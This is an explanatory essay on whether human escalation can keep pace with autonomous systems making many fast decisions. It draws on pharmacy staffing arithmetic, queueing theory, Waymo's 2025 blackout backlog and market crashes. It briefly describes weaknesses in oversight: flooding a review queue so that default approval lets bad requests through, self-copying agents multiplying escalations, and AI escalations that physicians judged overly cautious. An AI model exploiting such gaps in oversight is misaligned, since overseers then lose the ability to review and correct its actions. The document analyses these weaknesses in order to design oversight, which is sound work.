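# Whether human escalation can scale to high-volume, high-speed autonomous decisions

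## What escalation is and why volume and speed threaten it

Escalation means that an autonomous system passes a case to a person to decide. For example, a fraud filter escalates an odd transfer when it freezes the transfer until an analyst has looked at it. A system's escalation rate is the share of its decisions that it passes on. Many plans for keeping people in charge of AI rely on escalation at some point. It is under strain because some systems now make millions of decisions a day, and some act faster than a person can read a sentence.

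The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions use personal data, describes a typical case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). A program that checks welfare claims finds income records that contradict what the claimant declared. The program should alert an official and hand over the claim, but it may not. The EDPS lists the belief that systems hand over unusual cases among the flawed assumptions about automation, because a system can register high uncertainty and still proceed if nobody built it a way to defer.

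*Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a paper on software built around AI agents (programs that carry out many-step tasks with little supervision), describes three ways a handover can start. The designers can set a checkpoint in advance where a certain kind of action always stops for review. The agent can ask for help when it is uncertain or the user's intention is unclear. Or the program that coordinates the agents can call for a person when something looks wrong across the whole job, such as unusual behavior or rising cost. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) explains that whoever sets these triggers has to weigh the delay and drain on attention that an interruption causes against the risk that an agent allowed to proceed will make an error nobody can undo.

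Appeals and audits also bring people in, but the affected person starts an appeal by objecting to a decision, and overseers start an audit to check the system's record for errors. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) has separate entries for escalation procedures, appeals by affected individuals and audits of decision logs. (It also uses "escalation" in a different sense, for a dispute between two human reviewers that goes up to senior management.) Appeals and audits usually come after the decision. They can repair harm and help designers learn, but they do not let a person review a case before the system acts. Appeals are also limited because people do not always know that a machine made a decision about them.

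With a human in the loop, a system acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, so the action goes ahead if the person does nothing. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) used these terms to classify robotic weapons, and called weapons that select and strike targets without any human input "out of the loop". *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, traces most disputes about "human oversight" to confusion over which of the two arrangements people mean. Its own framework allows a human on the loop only for actions that are reversible and limited in their consequences. Escalation combines the two arrangements, with a person in the loop for the cases that the system passes on and at best on the loop for everything else.

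### When two duties collide

Some cases need a person because the machine lacks information, and others because its instructions conflict. A norm conflict occurs when two applicable duties require incompatible actions and no rule says which prevails. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) explains the idea with an employee called Andy, who must go to work every weekday but may ask for a day off. That pair is harmless because the permission overrides the obligation. But an agent that has two duties at the same moment and can fulfil only one must violate the other, as *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) observes.

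Formal logic does not help much when two duties conflict. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) describes normative explosion, where under the standard logic of duty a single conflict implies that everything is obligatory. Logicians can prevent this only by weakening principles that otherwise seem self-evident, and doing so still does not rank the two duties. Somebody has to rank them, either beforehand in a priority rule or when the case arises.

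Suppose an automated pharmacy service handles 1,000,000 requests a day, and in 0.1% of them, or 1,000 a day, two duties conflict. The service must supply urgent medicine without delay, but it must not dispense while a possible dangerous interaction with another drug is unresolved. If a pharmacist needs six minutes to examine each case, these cases require 100 hours of work a day. Every minute of delay also breaches the duty to supply. If the service follows the usual advice to stop and ask when in doubt, it therefore puts the duty not to dispense ahead of the duty to supply while it waits for an answer.

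A smaller, real service similar to the invented one began in January 2026, when Utah launched a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) lists automatic escalation among its safeguards. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* required a licensed practitioner to authorize every request in the first phase. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that over the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and did not approve the other 28%. Physicians judged 31% of those escalations overly cautious.

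An escalation rate of 28% is 280 times the one in the invented pharmacy. At a million requests a day, it would send 280,000 cases to people. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the Utah cases covered many kinds of clinical doubt, not just norm conflicts, the sample was small, Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, and there is good reason to be cautious in a new pilot. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Still, the assumed rate of 0.1% looks low.

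### Too many cases, or too little time

Escalation can fail in such a service because there are too many cases for the people available, or too little time for any person to respond. Writers on AI oversight often mention volume and speed together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that act "faster and at greater scale" than their overseers can follow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses chat applications with millions of users as an example of decisions that come too quickly for a human in the loop. But the number of users affects volume. A chat reply would come just as fast with one user, and one supervisor could then read every reply before it went out, if the user did not mind waiting.

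*The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) describes the volume problem by comparing G, the rate at which decisions needing approval arise, with H, the rate at which a person can meaningfully verify them. While G is no greater than H, reviewers can engage with each decision. Once G passes H, they have less time for each decision and check it less well. When G is far above H, reviewers approve decisions as a formality, relying on surface signals instead of understanding. For a whole staff, the equivalent of H is review capacity, the number of cases that the available people can examine properly in a given time.

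Speed makes escalation fail when a person needs more time to notice a flag, understand the case and answer than there is between the flag and the deadline for acting. This is true even if the system escalates only one case a year. Hiring more people does not solve the problem, because a thousand pharmacists can work through more cases than one can, but they cannot examine a single case much faster.

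Human review can fail even when decisions don't have to be made within seconds. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each person got. Client advisors had the authority to override the algorithm, but they could not supervise it in any meaningful way. The EDPS names excessive workloads among the causes. Advisors also lacked training and clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides, so the case does not isolate the effect of volume.

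The reverse case is the C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. The US Army first deployed it in Iraq in 2005, and 22 of the systems reportedly made a little over 100 successful intercepts, few enough for a single officer to have gone through in a few days. But the operator has only half a second to override the machine, according to the robotics writer Peter W. Singer, quoted by Human Rights Watch. Singer adds that few operators are willing to challenge the machine because they think its judgment is better than theirs. Human Rights Watch classes such defense systems as automatic rather than fully autonomous, but notes that commentators have questioned how effective the human supervision is.

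The pharmacy has both problems, and volume makes the speed problem worse. A six-minute delay may be acceptable for most urgent prescriptions, but a new conflict arrives about every 86 seconds. With one pharmacist on duty, about four more arrive during each examination. A case that would have been answered in time then waits behind fifty others until it is too late. Backlogs like this are probably one reason people treat the two problems as one.

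### Wiener's argument from slowness

The worry about speed predates today's autonomous systems. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described it in a December 1959 lecture, which *Science* published the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Wiener (1960) was responding to people who thought that humans would always be able to correct a machine they had made.

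Wiener's argument starts from the premise that machines act far faster than people over a limited range of tasks. He grants that any machine's behavior may eventually be comprehensible in principle, but people may come to understand it only long after the machine has finished acting. His most important premise is that human action is feedback action. To avert a disaster, a person needs both a switch that would stop the machine and the information that now is the time to use it. Wiener compares the overseer to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because they no longer sense their body's position.

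When a machine processes incoming data faster than people can, they may not know when to turn it off until it is too late. Wiener warns that because humans are slow, "our effective control of our machines may be nullified". He concludes that if a machine acts too fast and irrevocably for people to interfere once it has started, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

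This argument depends on how late the overseer learns of a problem compared with how fast the damage builds up, not on how many decisions the machine makes. It can apply over months as well as split seconds. In one of Wiener's examples, the owner of a bottle factory goes bankrupt because he learns six months late that he should have stopped production. The argument holds only where action is both fast and irrevocable, so a machine that can pause avoids the problem. Escalation is meant to provide that pause by having the machine raise the alarm, so that the person no longer has to work out when to intervene. This helps only if the machine detects the right cases and pausing does little harm, but in the pharmacy pausing is itself harmful.

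Modern law faces the same difficulty. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, though the EU has postponed this obligation to December 2027 at the earliest. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that this requirement suits AI agents. An emergency switch triggered by certain events works only if someone can specify those events in advance. Rolling back an agent's work requires a safe earlier state to return to, and there may be none after an irreversible step.

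### The present dispute

Some people conclude that case-by-case human review can no longer work. Emre Kazim, who co-runs the AI governance company Holistic AI, called it "a comforting fiction" in SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall* (2026). Kazim argues that a single fraud model may evaluate millions of transactions an hour, and that human reviewers can at best explain a machine-speed failure after the damage is done. Kazim therefore wants one AI to monitor another, while people set the limits and answer for the results. Kazim has a commercial interest in this proposal. It would end human inspection of every decision but keep escalation, because the monitoring AI would still refer material risks to humans.

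*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also starts from the premise that people cannot approve each step of an agent's long chain of actions, but it keeps human decisions at points defined by risk and reversibility. This is close to the view that review can work if it is better targeted. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) supports that view. It finds that reviewer fatigue makes safety peak at an escalation rate below 100%, because each approval request uses up attention and makes rubber-stamping more likely. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) derive a rule under which a language model should pass a question to an expert only when the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the cost of review, including the added congestion in the queue. They assume that the experts are always right, which is hard to reconcile with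 the evidence on fatigue.

Others would limit automation to what people can supervise. The EDPS checklist sets a maximum workload for each reviewer's shift and advises against deploying any system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a similar mechanism, in which a surge of escalations automatically narrows what the system may do or brings in a second approver. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI wears down the vigilance and skill that oversight requires, which is a reason for caution about how much people can supervise at all. They want developers to treat the needs of overseers as seriously as the capability of agents. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) concedes, however, that cutting a system's speed or scope to match its supervisors makes it less valuable.

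Under Kazim's approach, people would write the pharmacy's rule for drug conflicts, a second AI would enforce it, and only the gravest cases would go to a pharmacist. Aiming review better would mean ranking the 1,000 daily conflicts and having pharmacists review those where a mistake would do most harm, although critics suspect that reviewing a small share of cases is only symbolic. Restraint would mean accepting no more requests than the pharmacists can support, so some patients would have to get urgent medicine elsewhere. It is unclear whether the EDPS's advice would rule the service out, because the checklist does not define "frequent", and although only one request in a thousand needs a pharmacist, that is still a new case every minute and a half.

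## How many reviewers a given volume of decisions needs

Four quantities determine how many people a service needs for its escalated cases:

reviewers = decisions × escalation rate × review time ÷ productive time per reviewer

In the pharmacy example, the 1,000 cases a day take 100 hours. A pharmacist with six working hours who spends 80% of them on cases contributes 4.8 hours, so the service needs about 21 pharmacists each day. If each works five days a week, the service has to employ about 30.

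The number of pharmacists needed is proportional to both the volume of requests and the escalation rate. With 100 times as many requests, the pharmacy would need about 2,083 pharmacists a day. To keep the original number of pharmacists, it would have to cut the escalation rate from 0.1% to 0.001%, or one request in 100,000. At the 28% escalation rate in Doctronic's Utah pilot, the original million requests would occupy more than 5,800 pharmacists.

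Review time is the easiest of the four figures to understate. If the pharmacy allows three minutes a case instead of six, it needs only 11 pharmacists, but the arithmetic doesn't show that they may now miss drug interactions they used to catch. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes how software teams can get into this position when a fleet of coding agents increases its output until reviewers skim, queues stall or the team weakens its approval gate. The formula gives a meaningful answer only if review time is measured by watching people examine cases properly.

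### Why cases wait even when there is enough staff

The formula matches a day's staff to a day's work, but cases don't arrive evenly. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, describes the waits that result. Under Little's law, one of its most general results, the average number of open cases equals the rate at which cases arrive multiplied by the average time each stays open. If 1,000 cases arrive a day and each stays open for three hours, then on average 125 patients are waiting for a decision. The law holds however irregular the arrivals are, provided the backlog does not keep growing. An inspector who knows the arrival rate can therefore work out the average delay by counting open cases, without timing any.

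The length of the wait depends mainly on use, the share of a reviewer's time on duty that goes into examining cases. For a single reviewer who takes cases in order of arrival, the standard formula is:

average wait = use ÷ (1 − use) × average review time

It assumes that cases arrive at random and independently of each other, and that review times vary a good deal around their average. With six-minute reviews it gives these waits:

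| Use | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6 minutes |
| 80% | 24 minutes |
| 90% | 54 minutes |
| 95% | 1 hour 54 minutes |
| 99% | 9 hours 54 minutes |

Waits climb steeply as staff approach full use because idle time can't be saved for later. A pharmacist with a quiet 15 minutes can't review cases that haven't arrived yet, but a cluster of cases leaves a backlog that only later spare time can clear. At 99% use, an eight-hour shift has about five spare minutes. At 100%, the queue grows without limit, even though there are exactly enough staff for the average caseload.

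The average also hides the longest delays. At 80% use, the average wait is 24 minutes, but about 11% of cases wait more than an hour. If patients need an answer within an hour, the pharmacy will miss that deadline in those cases.

Large teams do much better. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposed architecture for controlling AI agents while they run, applies the formula for several reviewers who share one queue:

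average wait = P ÷ (cμ − λ)

Here c is the number of reviewers, μ the number of cases each can handle in an hour, λ the number of escalations an hour, and P the probability that all reviewers are busy when a new case arrives. (With one reviewer, P equals the fraction of time that reviewer is busy, and the formula reduces to the simpler one.) Suppose all 21 pharmacists work the same six hours and receive 168 cases an hour, which keeps them busy 80% of the time. About one case in four then has to wait, and the average wait over all cases is 21 seconds, compared with 24 minutes for one pharmacist working alone and equally busy.

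For this reason a large team also needs proportionally less slack. *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems* (van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart, 2017), a survey, explains the square-root rule for staffing. The rule takes the load, which is the number of reviewers the work would keep busy all the time, and adds a margin proportional to the load's square root, because random fluctuations grow only that fast. The pharmacy's load over a six-hour day is 16.7 pharmacists, and adding one square root, 4.1, gives the earlier figure of 21. At 100 times the volume, the load is 1,667 and its square root is only 41, so about 1,708 pharmacists would be enough, compared with 2,083 if staff grew in proportion to volume.

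That saves 375 pharmacists, but pooling can't reduce the 1,667 needed for the work itself. Pooling would also keep everyone examining cases almost 98% of the time, and people get worse at this over long sessions. The rule also assumes that any reviewer can take any case. A team that splits into specialists becomes several small teams, each with its own queue.

### When cases arrive together

All of these results treat cases as independent, but often they aren't, because one faulty drug record or regulator's warning can create conflicts in many patients' cases at once.

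Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, studied this problem for centers where remote operators help driverless cars. In their design, a car that is unsure about the road ahead sends the center a request for help with its current state. Operators then receive many simulations of possible futures based on that state all at once, so jobs arrive in batches. The study calculated how many operators American cities would need to keep the chance of exceeding capacity at 0.1%. Los Angeles, with slightly more than twice as many miles driven as Minneapolis, needed only 84% more operators, which is the usual economy of scale. But doubling the batch size exactly doubled the number of operators needed. A planner who treats batches only as a higher average arrival rate will always hire too few operators.

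Their approximation implies that the pharmacy would need roughly 26 pharmacists, rather than 21, to keep the same margin if its 1,000 daily cases came ten at a time. Batches can be much larger. Suppose a new safety warning about a common drug produces 3,000 conflicts in one hour. If all 21 pharmacists are on duty and each clears ten cases an hour, they clear 210 in the first hour and need over 13 more hours for the remaining 2,790, even if no other case arrives.

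Clearing the backlog would take far longer in practice, because pharmacists go home and ordinary cases keep coming. Working at full capacity for their six hours, the 21 pharmacists can handle 1,260 cases a day. The normal load takes up 1,000 of those, leaving 260 a day for the backlog, which would last more than eleven days. The service would still look adequately staffed on an annual average.

### The San Francisco blackout

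Something like this happened to Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, in December 2025. Driverless vehicles escalate to people called remote assistants. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes the arrangement at the driverless-truck company Aurora in reply to questions from Senator Edward Markey. The truck sends a request for help, a specialist supplies context, such as details of an unusual road closure, and the truck follows the advice only if it can do so safely. Waymo's letter to Markey describes a similar arrangement. Its agents do not watch the cars. An agent takes a request, usually answers within seconds, and returns to a common pool to await the next.

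Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of February 17, 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars providing over 400,000 rides a week. That is one agent for every 43 cars, or for every 34 rides an hour. Waymo has not published an exact figure for how long each request takes. If each takes half a minute, agents who are busy 80% of the time could answer an average of nearly three requests per ride, which looks like comfortable capacity.

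On December 20, 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and turned off its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a human agent that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and the outage caused "a concentrated spike in these requests". A backlog built up, answers came late, and waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

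The city's account is harsher. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports from a March 2, 2026 hearing that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and emergency workers moved at least two of them. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire that started the blackout. The same surge slowed the hotline that emergency workers use to reach Waymo, so the people trying to clear the streets had to wait too.

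Each car's request for confirmation was reasonable, but the requests were correlated. One agent can serve 43 cars when the cars need help at different times and for different reasons. Here, a large part of a city's fleet requested the same kind of confirmation at once. Waymo says that its confirmation checks dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. The checks were safe for a small fleet but failed when the fleet grew.

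A shortage of agents may not fully explain the delays. If each of the 1,500 stalled cars had needed one half-minute answer, 70 agents could have handled them all in about 11 minutes. Cars that started moving again would have met more dark signals, and nobody outside Waymo knows how many agents were on duty that night, but a 40-minute delay to an ambulance suggests that something else also went wrong. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculated that wireless networks may have failed, the cars may have rejected the advice they got, or Waymo may have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests beyond its capacity. He writes that a poor system could create spiraling delays worse than the shortage alone would produce. Waymo's mention of a backlog best fits this explanation. Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures of the jams.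 If agents take requests in order of arrival, they may spend time on a car that cannot move until someone frees the one in front.

Waymo apologized at the hearing. It has since given its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they cross dark intersections more decisively and request help less often. It also trained its hotline staff further and set up a system for prioritizing problems. But it would not tell the supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic, when it would have more capacity, or the ratio of remote operators to cars, though it had published worldwide totals of each two weeks earlier.

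The most important missing number is the escalation rate. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven companies he questioned refused to disclose how often remote assistants intervene. Markey has asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. Without that rate, outsiders cannot tell whether Waymo has enough agents, even though they can count them.

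### What to do when nobody is free

An overflow rule determines what a system does with an escalated case when no reviewer is free. If nobody chooses a rule, the usual result is that the case waits. That does little harm to a suspicious bank transfer and a great deal when the waiting case is a car in front of an ambulance. Besanson therefore compares the expected wait with what he calls the reversibility window, the time in which someone could still undo the action without the costs mounting. When the wait is longer than the window, the escalation is too slow to be of use. (He uses the average wait, which is too lenient, for the reason given above: many cases wait far longer than the average.)

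Besanson's own rule is to block any decision that no reviewer answers in time. In his worked example, an AI agent tries to place a purchase order of €50,000 or more. The order goes to a manager, and the system refuses it if no manager answers within 600 seconds. He rejects automatic approval because it makes escalation meaningless when reviewers are overloaded, which is the opposite of what the EU's AI Act intends.

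This is convincing for purchase orders, where a refusal causes a delay and the agent can try again. In the pharmacy, blocking would leave every patient in the queue without urgent medicine, even though nobody had examined any of their cases. A truck on a freeway cannot simply stop either. Interiano says that if no specialist answers, Aurora's truck carries out a safe maneuver such as pulling off the freeway. How well blocking works depends on how safe the default action is, and some situations have no safe default.

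Approval by default keeps the service running, and most flagged cases may be harmless. But it removes human review just when a common cause has made an unusual number of cases go wrong, and it lets anyone get a bad request through by flooding the queue first. Services can also drift into it without adopting it as a rule, when tired reviewers approve whatever is in front of them to reduce the backlog.

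A machine can also decide the cases that reviewers have no time for. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) describes a model that gives a set of possible answers, built so that the set misses the truth in no more than a chosen share of cases. If the set contains exactly one answer, the system acts on it; otherwise it sends the case to an expert. When the experts are too busy, the system raises the permitted share of misses. This shrinks the sets, so more of them contain just one answer and fewer cases go to experts.

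This method has the merit of showing the operator how far overload has weakened the guarantee. Using it still means accepting more errors because people are busy, and the guarantee may not hold at all in an emergency, because methods of this kind usually assume that new cases resemble the ones used for calibration. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models the same pressure as a penalty that rises faster and faster as the queue lengthens, which is a reason to let the escalation threshold depend on the load.

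Narrowing what the system may do reduces the number of cases that arrive, unlike waiting, blocking, approving or handing over to a machine, which deal with cases after they arrive. Waymo did this when it suspended service during the blackout, but by then the streets were full of stalled cars. It acted late again on November 18, 2026, when several robotaxis caused traffic jams on flooded streets before the company halted them, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026). *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) reports that five days later Waymo acted in advance, stopping all service in San Francisco from 4 am because of incoming storms.

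Narrowing seems the best of these rules for predictable bursts. Storms are forecast, and a drug regulator's warning has a publication date, so the pharmacy could stop taking requests for that drug until its staff had caught up. A fire at a substation comes without warning. Narrowing also shifts the burden to people who wanted the service, and that burden grows as they come to depend on it. A city can go without robotaxis for a few days more easily than patients can go without their pharmacy.

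### Setting limits in advance

Several proposals from 2026 would require operators to set workload limits before reviewers are overloaded. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, with separate limits for different levels of risk. Operators would track how long decisions have waited in the queue, how long reviewers spend on each approval, how often they overrule the system, and how many deliberately planted errors they catch. Once the load passes the limit, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. A short queue could mean that there are enough reviewers or that they are approving decisions without reading them, and the planted errors help to distinguish the two.

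*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) caps review time instead of the number of cases. An institution might limit its examiners to a combined 100 hours of review a week. A submission enters the queue directly only if the submitter has proved their identity and is within a personal allowance, and the submission scores low enough on an automatic measure of difficulty. Because the cap counts the hours reviewers actually spend, it protects them even when the automatic score misjudges difficulty. Submissions that exceed the limits take another route, which also has limited capacity, and the paper warns that a second queue will form there if too many people use it. The cap keeps reviewers from having to rush, but on its own it doesn't help the people still waiting when the week's hours run out.

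In *Law at the Speed of AI*, the AI agent's legal mandate fixes the escalation rate. A component outside the agent decides what to escalate, so the agent cannot hide a case or invent one. An agent that can copy itself can multiply escalations faster than the responsible person can read them, even if each copy keeps to its own limit, so the mandate also sets a rate for the whole group. If the group exceeds it, the system narrows what the group may do or stops it from making more copies until the person has caught up. No agent may approve an escalation from its own copy.

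Requiring a second approver, one of the paper's responses to a flood of escalations, could make things worse. It may stop a tired reviewer from approving cases without proper review, but it doubles the work per case when there is least time for it. The 21 pharmacists would clear 105 cases an hour instead of 210. A limit on the escalation rate can also do harm if operators treat it as a quota. A service can stay under the limit by taking fewer risky actions or by letting more of them through without asking. The escalation rate looks the same either way, but only the first option keeps the person in charge.

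Under all of these proposals, whoever sets the trigger for escalation should know how many reviewers there are. Besanson says this explicitly, but one of his remedies for slow review, escalating earlier, is hard to reconcile with it. Escalating earlier gives people more time for each case, but by his own account a stricter trigger also sends them more cases and lengthens the queue. So far these are designs and recommendations, without published results from services that have run at their limits for long.

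### Whether better systems escalate less

Under the staffing formula, the number of reviewers stays the same only if the escalation rate falls by the same factor that volume grows. If requests double every year, the rate has to halve every year. Developers can argue that systems will need less help as they improve, but if the rate falls more slowly than this, the number of reviewers still grows, though less quickly than volume. For example, if the rate falls in inverse proportion to the square root of volume, 100 times as many requests need ten times as many pharmacists, about 208.

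Waymo's letter provides the best evidence that rates do fall. Waymo says that requests for assistance do not grow one-to-one with miles driven, because software improvements have "materially reduced" the number per mile, and it expects this to continue. It adds that the cars resolve the vast majority of their requests themselves before an agent answers, so a request often takes no human time. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that the rate falls as fast as mileage rises. If requests per mile dropped by a third while miles tripled, the agents would have twice as much to do. Waymo uses request numbers by city and time of day to plan its staffing, but has not released them.

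The staffing figures suggest that requests are still common. Daw and colleagues assumed that a car would request help about as often as test drivers had to take over from the software, which for Waymo was once every 11,154 miles in 2018. At that rate, the four million miles that Waymo now drives each week would produce about 360 requests, or two an hour. No company would keep 70 people on duty for so few requests. The agents also have other duties, such as checking whether a cabin is clean, but cars evidently request help far more often than test drivers took over in 2018.

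Whether the rate can keep pace probably depends on where the new volume comes from. If a service grows by handling more of the same cases, its developers can fix each common source of confusion once, and every later case benefits. The power-cut update, for example, should prevent thousands of requests in the next blackout. But when a service expands into new places or new kinds of work, it meets new difficulties as fast as it solves the old ones. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as Waymo expands to 15 American cities, its cars keep running into situations they aren't prepared for. The floods of November 2026 came eleven months after the blackout and stopped the cars for a different reason.

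The escalation rate can even rise. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates a software team in which AI agents do much of the work and ask people for help at a certain rate per finished item. That rate rises as technical debt (accumulated shortcuts that make code harder to change) builds up, so more output brings more escalations, and poor output brings even more. The rise is an assumption of the simulation, not a measured result, but it is a reasonable assumption for any system that has to work with the results of its own earlier decisions.

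A better model can spare pharmacists many pointless reviews by lowering the false alarm rate, which is the share of acceptable cases it flags, but it cannot resolve norm conflicts, in which two duties are incompatible. If 0.1% of patients need a medicine at once and also face an unresolved risk of interaction, a perfect system would escalate exactly those patients, and a system that had been missing some of them would escalate more after an upgrade. These escalations become less frequent only when the facts change, for instance because a faster test resolves the doubt about the interaction, or when someone writes a rule that says which duty prevails.

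Falling request rates also make bursts of requests more dangerous. Waymo says its staffing will follow the frequency of requests, which is sensible on an ordinary day. But if the company cuts its pool of agents as requests per car fall, there will be more cars on the road and fewer agents to help them in the next unfamiliar emergency. The number of cars a city-wide event can stop grows with the fleet, however rarely the average car needs help in a normal week. To cope with such an event, a service has to staff for its largest plausible burst or be able to withdraw its system before the burst arrives.

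## What happens when decisions outrun human response

Hiring can shorten a queue, but some cases have deadlines shorter than the time one person needs to deal with them. For a person to prevent harm, five steps have to fit into the time before the harm becomes irreversible:

detection + notification + understanding + decision + execution < time until harm is irreversible

The time on the right is the time budget. Detection ends when the system registers that something is wrong. Notification includes any wait in a queue before the case reaches a person. The person then has to understand the case and choose what to do, and someone or something has to carry out the choice. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, similarly divides an overseer's work into monitoring, deciding and intervening.

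Suppose a patient of the automated pharmacy needs a medicine within an hour. The software spots the conflict in a second, the case waits 24 minutes, a pharmacist examines it for six, and staff take ten more to pack and hand over the medicine. The patient gets it in about 40 minutes. If the wait grows to two hours, the medicine comes too late, but the pharmacy can solve that by hiring. Now suppose another patient needs an antidote within 12 minutes. Examination, packing and handover take 16 minutes even if a pharmacist is free at once, so hiring more staff to shorten the wait would not help.

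Extra people shorten some of the steps. Several watchers will usually notice a danger sooner than one, and a colleague can look up records while the pharmacist reads the prescription. But most of a judgment is hard to divide because each step depends on the one before. Ten pharmacists who each examine the whole case still need about six minutes, and then the service has ten opinions to reconcile. It could act on the first answer, but that favors the pharmacist who checked least.

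### How fast people respond

People respond fastest to a signal that needs no interpretation. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) asked 1,469 adults to press a button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. The adults took 231 milliseconds on average, or 213 after the researchers subtracted equipment delays. People take longer when they have to choose between four responses, with average times in large samples ranging from about 518 to 728 milliseconds, according to *Age-related slowing of response selection and production*. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realize that the king is in checkmate, according to Johnson, Zhao and colleagues in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012). In many areas of activity, they write, the fastest someone can notice such a cue and physically react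 is about one second.

Research on partly self-driving cars shows how long people take to respond when they also have to make sense of a situation. These cars drive themselves until they reach a limit, then signal the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on these takeovers. In one collection of 520 takeovers it cites, drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to make their first deliberate steering or braking movement, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In another, of 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds. Drivers take longer in more complicated scenes. In one experiment, young drivers with no other task needed 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 in dense traffic.

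*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites earlier findings that takeover time alone does not show whether a takeover was safe, because drivers also need to understand the situation. For this reason, Liang and colleagues define the time budget as the predicted takeover time plus a buffer. In the experiments they compared, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to take over, and the recommended budgets left them a further 6 seconds, for a total of more than three times the average takeover time. The average is also a poor basis for a deadline because a minority of drivers take far longer than the rest.

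Liang and colleagues found that outcomes get worse again when drivers get more warning than they need. Drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Taking over a car is also an easy case, since the driver can see the road and already knows how to drive. A pharmacist or fraud analyst starts with an unfamiliar file and usually needs minutes.

### Price crashes in under 1.5 seconds

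Stock markets have the best record of events that end before anyone can respond. Johnson and colleagues searched stock prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden crashes and spikes. They defined a crash as a price ticking down at least ten times without ticking up, and falling by more than 0.8%, in less than 1.5 seconds. A spike was the same in the other direction. They found 18,520 such events, roughly a dozen per trading day. Two of the events they illustrate lasted 25 milliseconds each, about a ninth of the time people take to press a button when a shape appears.

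Johnson and colleagues also found that short events differ statistically from longer ones. The sizes of events lasting more than a second closely follow a power law, a pattern common in market prices over longer periods. The pattern breaks down as shorter events are included. The researchers interpret this as a transition from a market that people and machines share to one in which only machines set prices. The transition for crashes begins at about 650 milliseconds, the same as the grandmaster's time. This evidence is indirect because the data don't identify who made the trades, and the researchers invite other explanations.

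Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, applied almost the same definition to 100 heavily traded American stocks. They found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Much of the increase came from American Airlines, which had 444 events on January 28, 2021, during a short squeeze, when traders who had bet against the stock rushed to buy it back. Even without those events, the count nearly doubled. These numbers are not comparable with the earlier 18,520, which came from a different set of stocks.

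Henrichs and colleagues attribute most events to brief shortages of liquidity, when so few standing orders are near the current price that a modest trade moves it a long way. They doubt that fast machines are the main cause. A human trader can place such a trade as easily as a program can. Their earlier work on 2007 and 2008 supports this view, as 60% of the events were each set off by a single large order.

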